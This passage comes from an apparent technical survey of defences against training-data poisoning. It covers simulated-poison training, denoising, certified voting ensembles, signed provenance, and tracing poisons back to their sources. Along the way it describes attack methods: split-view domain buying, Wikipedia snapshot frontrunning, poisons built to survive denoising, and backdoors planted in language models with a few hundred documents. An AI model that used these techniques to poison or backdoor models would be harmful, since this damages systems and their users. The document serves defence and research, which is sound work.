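The main proposal of Geiping's 2021 paper is to let the network practise on poisons that the defender makes. For each batch of training images, the defender takes four steps:

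1. Split the batch at random into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the stand-in poisons.
3. Use a known attack to change the stand-in poisons slightly, so that they push the network towards the wrong label.
4. Train the network on both groups with their original labels.

The defender has an advantage because it has access to the network during training, while an attacker has to guess what the network will be like. Five steps of gradient matching per batch were enough, compared with 250 steps in the original attack.

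In tests on networks trained from scratch, the gradient matching attack succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence and in none of 20 trials with it. The attackers knew about the defence and had trained their own networks with the same method and settings. In transfer learning, the defence reduced the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack from 100% to 10%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and increased training time from eight minutes to 40.

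Those transfer-learning figures come from a version of the defence that turned three quarters of each batch into stand-in poisons. When it converted only half of each batch, accuracy was 89.8%, but the attack still succeeded 70% of the time. A team that weakens the defence to keep a little more accuracy may therefore lose most of the protection.

The defence seems to work by changing how the network handles a conflict between an image's features and its label. When an image of a frog has an aeroplane's features, the defended network classifies it as an aeroplane, in effect treating the "frog" label as a mistake. The decision boundary doesn't move to fit the poison, so the target stays on the aeroplane side.

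Two filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, stopped bullseye polytope in the same transfer-learning test with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers had given the filters the exact number of poisons, and this attack groups its poisons around the target, where a filter can find them easily.

### Limiting each example's influence

Differentially private training limits how much a model can depend on any one example. It shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length (clipping), then adds random noise to the batch's combined gradient. Clipping limits how much each poisoned example can change a model update, and the noise partly masks the remaining effect.

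The method comes from privacy research, where the aim is to prevent anyone from telling whether a certain person's record was in the training data. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any outcome *O* of training, it guarantees that

P(*O* given *D*′) ≤ exp(*a*) · P(*O* given *D*) + *b*

Smaller values of *a* and *b* give a stronger guarantee. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tested *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.05 in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (2024). Suppose *O* is a model that misclassifies the aeroplane, and training on clean data never produces such a model. With these settings, one poison can raise the probability of *O* to at most 5%. Applying the formula again gives 19% for two poisons and 56% for three, so the guarantee is worth little after the second poison, and the running example has 500.

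Differential privacy can still help in practice because most attacks are much weaker than the worst case its mathematical guarantee allows for. But an attacker who expects this defense can clip gradients and add noise to them in the same way while making the poisons.

### Removing the changes from training images

Random noise can mask the pixel changes in a poisoned image, but it also obscures part of the image itself. A method called friendly noise calculates in advance which noise will reduce accuracy least, then adds it to the training images along with a little random noise.

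Purification tries to restore the original picture. Hong and colleagues add random noise to every training image, then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. Removing the noise also removes most of the poison's changes. They do this once, before training, and can then use any training method.

Hong and colleagues compared this with several other defences on CIFAR-10, using 500 poisons and δ = 16. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor attack on networks trained from scratch. Adversarial training here is the ordinary kind, which prepares a network for altered test images. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy.

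| Defence | Bullseye polytope, transfer learning | Gradient matching, from scratch | Sleeper Agent, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 93.5% | 65% / 92.3% | 34% / 92.4% |
| Differential privacy | 7% / 93.9% | 4% / 76.0% | 5% / 74.8% |
| Adversarial training | 96% / 90.3% | 2% / 66.5% | 6% / 69.0% |
| Friendly noise | 10% / 90.2% | 8% / 87.6% | 14% / 87.4% |
| Diffusion denoising | 0% / 93.5% | 9% / 86.5% | 17% / 86.0% |

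Denoising reduces accuracy by almost nothing in transfer learning, but by about six percentage points when the network is trained from scratch on the purified images. The lowest attack success rates in the table partly reflect poor models, because a network that misclassifies a third of its test images will sometimes assign the attacker's intended label by accident.

The denoising row uses a small amount of noise, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. Raising σ to 0.25 cut the success rate of gradient matching to 3%, but accuracy fell to 72%. Noise at σ = 0.1 failed against poison made by limiting the total change to each image instead of the change to each pixel. Gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time, and Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 41% to 67%.

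Results for differential privacy vary even more. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded 7% of the time in Hong's test, with no loss of accuracy. In a similar transfer-learning test by Geiping and colleagues, it succeeded 85% of the time with the strongest noise they tried, and accuracy was only 70%. Differences in privacy settings and pretrained networks probably explain much of the gap, but a team still can't rely on a published figure for this defence.

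Purification can be slow. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes an earlier framework, PureGen, that moves a suspect image through many small random steps towards what is typical under a generative model, until the poison is gone. Some versions need hundreds of steps per image. *PUREVQ-GAN*'s faster method encodes each image using a limited set of codes and rebuilds it from them. A small pixel change often doesn't affect which codes are chosen, so it should disappear from the rebuilt image.

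The attacks in the table were not designed to survive denoising, and Hong and colleagues encourage others to develop attacks that are. For example, an attacker could run each poisoned sample through a public diffusion model while making it and keep only the changes that the model doesn't remove.

### Certificates from a majority vote

A certificate avoids this uncertainty because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The best-known method for producing one is Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020).

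1. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of *k* parts. The rule uses only the example itself, so adding or removing other examples doesn't affect where it goes.
2. The team trains a separate model on each part.
3. Every model votes on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

One planted example enters one part, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The attacker therefore has to affect at least half as many models as there are votes in the lead. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed numbering, which gives the exact formula

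certificate = ⌊(*v*₁ − *v*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

Here *v*₁ is the number of votes for the winner and *v*₂ is the number for the runner-up. The correction *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the team calculates this for every rival class and takes the smallest result.

Suppose 250 models vote on the aeroplane photograph from the running example. "Aeroplane" gets 150 votes, "frog" gets 60, and the other classes share the remaining 40. Aeroplane comes before frog in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering, so *t* is 0 and the certificate is 90/2, or 45. If 45 votes switched from aeroplane to frog, each would have 105, and aeroplane would win the tie. If frog came first in the numbering, the certificate would be 44.

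Each of these 45 changes is an insertion or a deletion. Altering an image counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one part and the new version may enter another. The certificate therefore covers only 22 altered images, while the attacker in the running example altered 500. If the team could assign images to parts by a record number that the attacker can't change, each altered image would stay in its part and the certificate would cover 45 altered images.

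With 250 models, the 500 poisons would probably reach about 216 of the parts, so there is no guarantee that the attack would fail. The attack might still fail, since each affected model would have only two or three poisons on average and might not switch its vote.

Even a unanimous vote among 250 models could not certify a prediction against 500 altered images. The largest possible certificate is *k*/2 insertions and deletions, where *k* is the number of models, and each altered image counts as one insertion and one deletion. Covering 500 altered images would therefore take at least 2,000 models, each trained on about 25 images, and models trained on so few images would rarely agree.

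In the published results, accuracy quickly becomes the limit. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified. The last column gives the total training time for all the models on one graphics processor.

| Dataset | Models | Median certificate | Clean accuracy | Total training time |
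|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 5.0 hours |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 2.7 hours |

The CIFAR-10 median of 9 covers four altered images out of 50,000. With 250 models, a single model is right only 35% of the time, so an average image gets about 88 correct votes. The lead of 150 to 60 in the example is therefore a favourable case.

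Levine and Feizi also report a version that tolerates 392 wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. Each model learns from all the images but only its own share of the labels. This version does not help when the attacker changes the images instead of the labels.

A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so an ensemble that would have been wrong without the attack remains wrong. The team can calculate a certificate without a clean dataset. If the data already contains poison, but no more changes than the certificate allows, the clean version would have produced the same answer. Certificates can also cover backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger alone wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

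*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later version that uses each example in several models, in a planned pattern that still limits how many votes the example can affect. Another later version, run-off election, adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. In Hong's tests, a run-off ensemble of 250 models had a clean accuracy of 70.2% and reduced the success rate of gradient matching to 10%. The attack altered 500 images, far more than such a vote could certify a prediction against.

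### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how far better voting can raise these certificates. If even the most efficient learning method needs *n* clean examples to make a particular prediction reliably, the paper conjectures that no defence using a training set of *N* examples can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones.

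Intuitively, a learner needs at least *n* clean examples. If a dataset of *N* examples contains *N*/*n* poisons, a random selection of *n* examples will contain one poison on average. With many more poisons than that, almost every selection large enough to learn from will contain at least one.

For example, if a CIFAR-10 prediction needs 1,000 images, *N*/*n* is 50. It would reach the 500 poisons in the running example only if 100 images, or ten per class, were enough. These numbers give only the order of magnitude, because the conjecture allows for an unknown constant factor.

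Wang and colleagues proved it for three simplified problems:

- In the easiest, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into *k* groups and has to find out only which label belongs to which group. This takes about *k* examples, and an attacker who controls about 1/*k* of the data can defeat any defence.
- In the hardest, there are *m* possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise each one. The corresponding figures are *m* and 1/*m*.
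- In the third, each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points around its own centre. The more the clouds overlap near the input, the more examples the learner needs and the fewer poisons it can tolerate.

They also prove a more general result about two possible sources of data that call for different predictions. If the sources are very similar, a learner needs many examples to tell them apart, and an attacker needs to change only a few examples to make one look like the other. This result supports the conjecture, but nobody has proved the conjecture for neural networks and ordinary photographs.

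The conjecture may also be too pessimistic about clean-label attacks. It assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can add or remove any examples, with any labels. A defence might tolerate more poisons if they must have correct labels and small pixel changes. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) makes a similar point about attacks on overall accuracy. The conjecture considers each test input separately, but one set of poisons may be unable to change the answers for many inputs at once.

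If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already close to the best possible defence. A team can divide *N* examples into *N*/*n* parts of *n* examples each, and the vote tolerates a number of poisons proportional to *N*/*n*. Improving it further requires models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this with better data augmentation, which roughly doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on traffic signs at similar accuracy.

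The conjecture also implies that a larger clean dataset should help the defender. Souly and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained language models, since 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size they tested. This is compatible with the conjecture, which is about the best possible defence, because ordinary training isn't designed to ignore a few unusual documents. A defender could use the extra data to train more models for a vote, but training hundreds of separate language models would be extremely expensive.

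### Limits on when an attack took place

Assuming a limit on the number of poisoned examples is of little use against an attacker who can add as many as they like, for example by opening more user accounts. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) propose limiting the attack's timing instead. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. A model is robust to an earliness of eight months if no attack that began within the last eight months of data collection can change its prediction, however many examples the attacker planted.

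Their defence also uses voting, but it divides the data by date. Each month the team trains one new model on the latest data, and the newest 24 models vote. An attack that began eight months ago can't have affected the 16 oldest models. If 13 of those classify a headline as "politics" and three as "travel", "politics" still wins by 13 to 11 even if all eight newer models vote for "travel".

Limits on an attack's duration work similarly, except that the affected models can be anywhere in the sequence. If each model uses *n* months of data, an attack that lasts τ months can affect at most τ + *n* − 1 models in a row. Training each model on a single month of data therefore gives the best protection.

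This is a suitable defense against the gradual attack that evades a drift check. Twenty days of poisoning span at most two calendar months, so they affect at most two of the 24 models, even if most of the data from those days is poisoned.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines published by the news site HuffPost between 2012 and 2017. The task was to predict which of 41 categories each headline belonged to. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of predictions were provably safe from attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Clean accuracy was close to that of a single undefended model, which was right only 54% of the time.

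Accuracy held up well partly because news changes quickly. A model trained on the latest month did slightly better than one trained on the latest year, so dividing the data by month didn't reduce accuracy overall. For travel headlines, though, a full year of data raised accuracy from 52% to 62%, and a task that changes slowly, such as recognising frogs, would probably lose more.

The guarantee assumes that attackers can't set the dates on their examples, so it depends on trustworthy timestamps. If an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures on it, the original publication dates will be years too early for the new pictures, but the download dates will be correct. The method also doesn't protect against an attacker who has been adding poison for several years.

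### Certificates for small changes

The Deep Partition Aggregation certificate assumes that the attacker can replace an image with anything, but a clean-label attacker can make only small changes. A certificate for small changes alone could in principle cover more poisons.

Hong and colleagues get one from diffusion denoising. They train many models, each on a version of the dataset with different random noise added and removed, and let the models vote. If a share *p* of them agree, the prediction is certified against any change to the training set smaller than

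*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. To allow for chance, they use a cautious estimate of *p*. The reasoning is that if large random changes to the data hardly ever alter the answer, a much smaller change can't alter it either, even if an attacker chooses it.

The certified changes are tiny, because *R* limits the total change to all the images together. In the running example, the attacker can change 3,072 values in each of 500 images by 8/255, for a total distance of √(500 × 3,072) × 8/255, or about 39 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Even if 10,000 models all agreed, *R* would be only about 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25.

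Denoising nevertheless stopped most attacks that were far too large to certify. Hong and colleagues suggest that either current attacks don't make full use of the changes they are allowed, or a better proof would give a larger certificate. If the first explanation is right, there is room for stronger attacks. Their certificate doesn't apply to backdoors, because the trigger changes the test input as well as the training data.

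*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) addresses both problems by setting separate limits on the number of altered examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. For a clean-label attack, the limit on label changes is zero. The attacker can alter examples but not add or remove any.

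Rose and Oprea's method trains each model on a small random sample of the data, with noise added to the images. In the running example, about 37% of random samples of 100 images would contain no poison, and most of the others would contain only one or two poisoned images. The noise only has to hide the changes in those few images. To calculate a certificate, they group the possible samples by how many poisons they contain, calculate a limit on the poison's effect for each group, and average the limits, weighted by how common each group is.

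Rose and Oprea say they are the first to certify this combination of sampling and noise against general limits on the size of each change. Their framework also reproduces several earlier certificates as special cases, so a team could compare different assumptions about an attacker without deriving a new proof each time.

Other recent work tries to certify a single model instead of an ensemble. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses one framework for poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning (removing the influence of certain training examples). It calculates how far the permitted changes to the data could move the model's weights during training. It assumes the attacker knows everything, including the initial weights. The method could also be combined with voting.

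*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method that is both sound and complete for standard, unmodified training. Such a method certifies a prediction if and only if an attacker couldn't change it. The paper's method uses mixed-integer programming, which solves optimisation problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. These problems often become very slow to solve as they grow, so exact certificates are likely to be practical for small models first.

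### The cost of repeated training

A production team has to repeat the computation for these defences every time it retrains. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models to calculate their certificates. At 15 seconds each, this took 1.7 days on one graphics processor, which is too slow for a pipeline that retrains daily on a single processor, even with these small images. Without a certificate, the same denoising needs only one pass of the diffusion model over the data and one training run.

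Partition ensembles take less compute to train than one might expect from the number of models, because each model is trained on only its own share of the data. But new examples will usually be spread across every part, so the team has to retrain all the models, and every prediction requires running all of them. Dividing the data by date avoids the retraining, since the team trains one new model per month and keeps the old ones.

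Lower accuracy is often the larger drawback. In Hong's tests, the run-off ensemble was 22 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the undefended model. Using it would make sense only if the mistake an attacker chose did far more harm than an ordinary one. For most products, denoising or simulated poisons are easier to justify, even though neither offers a useful guarantee against 500 poisons.

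A pretrained network can reduce both drawbacks. Wang and Feizi used the same public language model, RoBERTa, to turn every headline into features, and trained only a small final layer for each month. The system runs the large network once per headline, however many models vote. But the certificate covers only the headlines. If someone had poisoned the data used to train RoBERTa, all 24 models would share the fault, and the vote would offer no protection.

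## Provenance, access control and recovery

A team can also protect its training data without judging whether any one example is poisoned. It can keep a verifiable record of the data's provenance, meaning where the data came from and what people did to it. It can limit who adds data and how much they add, and keep enough old versions to undo an attack that gets through.

### Hashes, signatures and versions

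SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same number. Changing one pixel's value from 120 to 121 barely affects a drift check, but it completely changes the file's hash. If the team hashed a file before an attacker altered it, comparing hashes therefore detects a small change as reliably as a large one.

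Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposes a pipeline of hashed and signed stages for a model that recognises vehicles by their sound. For the 50,000 images in the running example, the pipeline would work roughly as follows.

1. When an image arrives, software calculates the hash *h* of its file.
2. The software joins the image's record number, its label *y* and *h*, then hashes the result: ℓ = SHA-256(number ‖ *y* ‖ *h*), where ‖ means joining. Changing the label now changes ℓ, even if the image stays the same.
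3. It hashes these values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on. After 16 rounds, one value remains, called the Merkle root, which depends on every image and label.
4. The person responsible for the data signs a manifest, which is a list of the records together with the root. Signing requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
5. Before training, the software recalculates the root from the stored files. If it doesn't match the signed root, training stops.

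Dahme applies the same procedure to each stage of the pipeline, from the raw recordings and labels to the finished model, and each stage checks the previous stage's signature before it starts. The tree of hashes also lets someone check a single image against the root using about 16 other hashes, without downloading the rest of the dataset.

The team keeps the signed root of every dataset release and records which release it used for each model. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their partners abroad, recommends a signed, append-only database. If someone crops an image, the cropped copy becomes a new record signed by that person. The agencies accept that a team may sometimes have to delete old material.

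A valid signature and a matching root prove that the data are bit-for-bit identical to what the key holder signed, but not that the data were harmless when signed. If an attacker posts 500 altered frog images on a website before the team collects them, the software hashes and signs those images along with everything else, and they pass every later integrity check. A dishonest signer or someone with a stolen key can also produce valid signatures.

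Dahme calls hashing and signing the only reliable defences against the attacks in the paper, but this is true only if the attacker acts after the data is first signed. In those attacks, someone with access to the pipeline relabels recordings of trucks as cars. With 48 labels changed, the model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars. The exact figures need some caution, since the largest test relabels 192 trucks and the paper puts only about 182 in the training set. These are also dirty-label attacks by an insider or intruder, whereas a clean-label attacker usually supplies the data from outside, before anyone has signed it.

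Signing is still useful against clean-label poisoning because it closes off the later stages of the pipeline to attackers. Without it, an attacker could break into a server after the team had filtered the data and add poisoned examples just before training.

### Pictures that change after collection

Large image datasets are often published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe an attack they call split-view poisoning, which exploits the time between the maintainer's visit to an address and the user's. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses.

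"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports the results of looking up every domain in ten datasets, along with the prices of those that had expired. By buying $60 worth of expired domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought.

| Dataset and year of release | Images listed | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
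|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05%, or 204,000 images |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10%, or 747,000 images |
| Conceptual 12M, 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12%, or about 14,000 images |
| FaceScrub, 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61%, or about 600 images |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its data for less than $1,000.

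The attack works only on people who download the images after the attacker buys the expired domains. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports two tests on a copy of LAION-400M, each of which replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. In the first, a model trained to match pictures with text gave the attacker's answer for a chosen image 60% of the time. In the second, a safety filter flagged a chosen harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The attacker can't change the captions but can put any picture under them, including one that doesn't fit, so these success rates may be higher than a strictly clean-label attack would achieve.

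Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for images that had changed on domains with a new owner. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, which belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. They found none in the parts of LAION-400M that they checked.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

The researchers' second attack, frontrunning, requires only brief control of a web page, whereas split-view poisoning requires lasting control. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole site, and a malicious edit made just before the software copies a page stays in the snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the site.

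English Wikipedia makes a snapshot twice a month. The software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker can use earlier snapshots to predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. About a third of edit reversals take more than an hour. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into the snapshot for 6.5% of articles. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

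They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on suspicious addresses would probably keep a real attacker below these percentages. But an attacker would need far less than 6.5% of the articles to plant 250 documents.

### What hashes stop, and what dataset owners changed

Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the maintainer publishes a hash of every image and users discard any download that doesn't match. They don't stop frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot when someone hashes it, and they don't protect against images that were poisoned from the start.

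Rejecting every image whose hash has changed discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes the hash.

A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of these images, but Carlini and colleagues reject it because attackers can design pictures to fool it. It seems especially unsuitable against clean-label poison, because it is meant to ignore differences as small as a change of at most 8 brightness levels.

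After the researchers contacted them, the owners of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual 12M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an option to check these hashes in img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the downloads they saw. The hashes protect only against changes made to an image after its hash was calculated. For LAION-400M, the hashes were probably calculated some time after release, since nobody had saved the original image files.

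Publishing hashes helps only if downloaders check them. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

To counter frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order or hold back each snapshot while trusted moderators remove bad edits. They estimate that extending the review time from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. But moderators can remove only what they recognise as malicious, so they would probably leave in a correct, well-written sentence that someone chose for its effect on a model.

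### Limits on who can contribute

An allow-list restricts collection to approved sources. It works well for a company that buys labelled photographs from three suppliers, but it is much harder to apply to the open web, where Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of trusted domains ad hoc. An approved domain can also expire and change hands, so the data collectors need to check its ownership again before each download.

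The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest accepting a picture and caption from the web only if they appear together on many different sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. But the rule would exclude most personal photographs and other material that appears only once, and it assumes that copies on different sites are independent.

A cap limits how much data any one contributor can supply. Whether it helps depends on how many poisons the attack needs, so a percentage that looks strict can still allow far more poisons than the attack needs. The table applies a cap of 0.1% of the training set to attacks from earlier sections and to the LAION-400M test. The poison counts are the ones the researchers used, and fewer might have been enough in some cases.

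| Attack | Poisons used | Training set | Allowed per contributor | Contributors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, dogs and fish | 1 | 1,801 images | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 50,000 images | 50 | 10 |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 6,000 | 600,000 files | 600 | 10 |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | about 640 | 1.28 million images | 1,280 | 1 |
| Replaced images, LAION-400M | 1,000 | 408 million images | 408,000 | 1 |
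| Gibberish backdoor, largest language model | 250 | 260 billion tokens | about 156,000 similar documents | 1 |

If the data has classes, a cap per class is more useful. If each contributor could supply at most 1% of a class, the ImageNet attack would need about 50 contributors instead of one. For web-scale data, the cap would have to be a small fixed number, such as ten documents from each unknown source. No cap would stop the attack in the first row, because it needs only one example.

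A cap also applies to each account or domain, so one person can get around it by using several. If an expired domain cost $10, placing 1,000 images under a limit of ten per domain would take 100 domains and cost $1,000, which many attackers could afford. A cap is therefore much stronger when each contributor has to sign a contract or prove their identity.

Delaying training on new data gives people time to find problems in it first. Besides the Gmail attacks, NIST describes two other real incidents in which attackers relied on models that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. In the other incident, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a malware classification service.

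A month's delay would have given Microsoft time to notice what users were teaching Tay. The same delay would be of little use for a spam filter, which has to learn about new spam quickly. A delay helps against clean-label poison only if something exposes the attacker in the meantime, such as a complaint about the same account elsewhere. The voting method that divides data by date doesn't need anyone to notice the poison, and it can turn an assumption about timing into a guarantee.

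Separation of duties means that nobody can add data, approve it, sign the manifest and release the model alone. If an employee adds 500 altered images of frogs, a colleague has to approve them, and the signed records show who did what. The colleague probably won't see anything wrong with the images, but they can ask why 500 frog images came from a new source. The employee also knows that an investigator could later trace the images back to them.

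### Going back to an earlier version

When a team finds that its model misclassifies an important input, the fastest response is to return to an older model, if it has kept one. The team can run the input through each stored model to see when the mistake first appeared. If the March model is right and the April model is wrong, the team can start by checking the examples added to the training set in between.

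This comparison can mislead because attacks often succeed in only some training runs, so the March model may have been trained on poisoned data without being compromised. The attacker may also have added poisons slowly over several months, with the April batch completing the set. The older model also lacks whatever the newer one had learned, so a malware detector can't stay on it for long.

### Tracing a mistake to its training examples

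Data attribution methods estimate which training examples are responsible for a model's output. A well-known one, the influence function, estimates the effect of each example separately, so it works poorly for poison in neural networks, where no single poisoned example has much effect. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried it on a dirty-label backdoor in CIFAR-10, and both precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days.

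Their own method starts from one misclassified input and repeatedly removes groups of innocent examples until only the poisons are left.

1. For each training example, calculate how the weights of the final layer would have to change for the model to forget it. "Forgetting" here means giving every class the same probability for that example.
2. Divide the examples into two groups with similar changes.
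3. For each group, make a copy of the model and briefly train it to forget that group while still giving the right labels for everything else.
4. Check whether the copy still makes the mistake. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, the group wasn't responsible and can be set aside.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no more groups can be ruled out.

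In symbols, let *x* be the misclassified input and *y* the wrong answer. *F* is the original model, *F*⁻ is the copy that has forgotten a group, and *L* is the loss. The group is innocent if

*L*(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*) ≤ *L*(*F*(*x*), *y*)

Suppose the model calls the aeroplane a frog. Forgetting a group of clean ship photographs doesn't make this mistake less likely, so the search discards that group. It keeps a group that contains the 500 altered frogs for the next round, because forgetting that group does make the mistake less likely. The search took at most four rounds in the dirty-label tests that the researchers examined in detail.

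The next table shows the results for clean-label attacks, each averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Attack | Dataset | Precision | Recall | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

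At the precision and recall in the first row, an investigator looking for 500 poisons would find 484 and wrongly suspect only about eight clean images. That is accurate enough to start questioning a supplier, unlike the results of a detector with 9% precision. The method has a large advantage over a detector because it starts from the mistake the attacker wanted.

Shan and colleagues also tried countermeasures an attacker might use to avoid being traced, and the most effective lowered precision and recall by less than four percentage points. The poisons the method misses may contribute little to the attack. In one dirty-label test, removing the missed poisons lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 points, while removing the same number of poisons at random lowered it by 1.02 points.

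The method needs the complete training set, the model and the training procedure, so a team that has deleted its old data can't use it. It also assumes that the attacker controls no more than half the data. It finds only the poisons behind the mistake under investigation, so tracing a second attack on the same model would require a mistake caused by that attack.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that identifies the participants responsible for an attack instead of the individual poisoned examples.

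### Removing the poison and retraining

Provenance records let a team trace suspicious examples to their sources. If 450 of 492 suspected images came from one account, the team can block the account and examine everything else it supplied. The account's owner may be innocent, since someone else could have taken over their website or stolen their password.

The team then removes the poisons and retrains the model. Retraining from scratch is safer than relying on the copy made for the investigation, which only approximates a model trained without the poisons. The team also has to retrain any models that were built from the poisoned one. It should then check that the new model gets the original input right, preferably over several training runs. The removed examples can also be used as the confirmed poisons that SAGE needs.

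### Noticing the failure

Poison forensics starts from a known mistake, but a targeted attack may never cause one that anyone notices. A malware detector that wrongly passes a file raises no alarm, so the company may learn of the mistake weeks later, while investigating a break-in, or not at all. NIST likewise describes poison forensics as a tool that a team can use after it has detected an attack on a released model.

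A team also can't trace every mistake. A CIFAR-10 model with 94.7% accuracy misclassifies about 530 of 10,000 test images even without an attack. Tracing them all at 20 minutes each would take more than a week, and nearly all would turn out to be ordinary errors. Every test in the table began with a successful attack. Shan and colleagues discuss how their method might tell poisoning from other causes, but leave a full study to others.

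Testing specific high-value inputs before each release can give the team a better starting point for tracing. For a malware detector, these inputs could be known dangerous files, and for a face recognition system, they could be photographs of people who must never get access. If the old model was right about one of these inputs and the new one is wrong, the team can hold back the release and begin tracing at once.

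The list should stay out of the training data and away from the people who supply that data. It can't cover every possible target or trigger, but a face recognition team could reasonably add sunglasses and hats to some of its test photographs.

Reporting accuracy for each class takes little extra work. Dahme points out that if a class makes up a share β of the test data, getting every example of it wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β. A failure that affects all trucks may therefore be hard to see in the overall figure but is obvious in the figure for trucks, although neither figure will reveal an attack on a single truck.

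Some mistakes can be found only when better information arrives. A security company could record its model's decisions and compare them with antivirus results from a month later. This finds failures that nobody thought to test for, but possibly after they have caused harm.

### Official guidance and law

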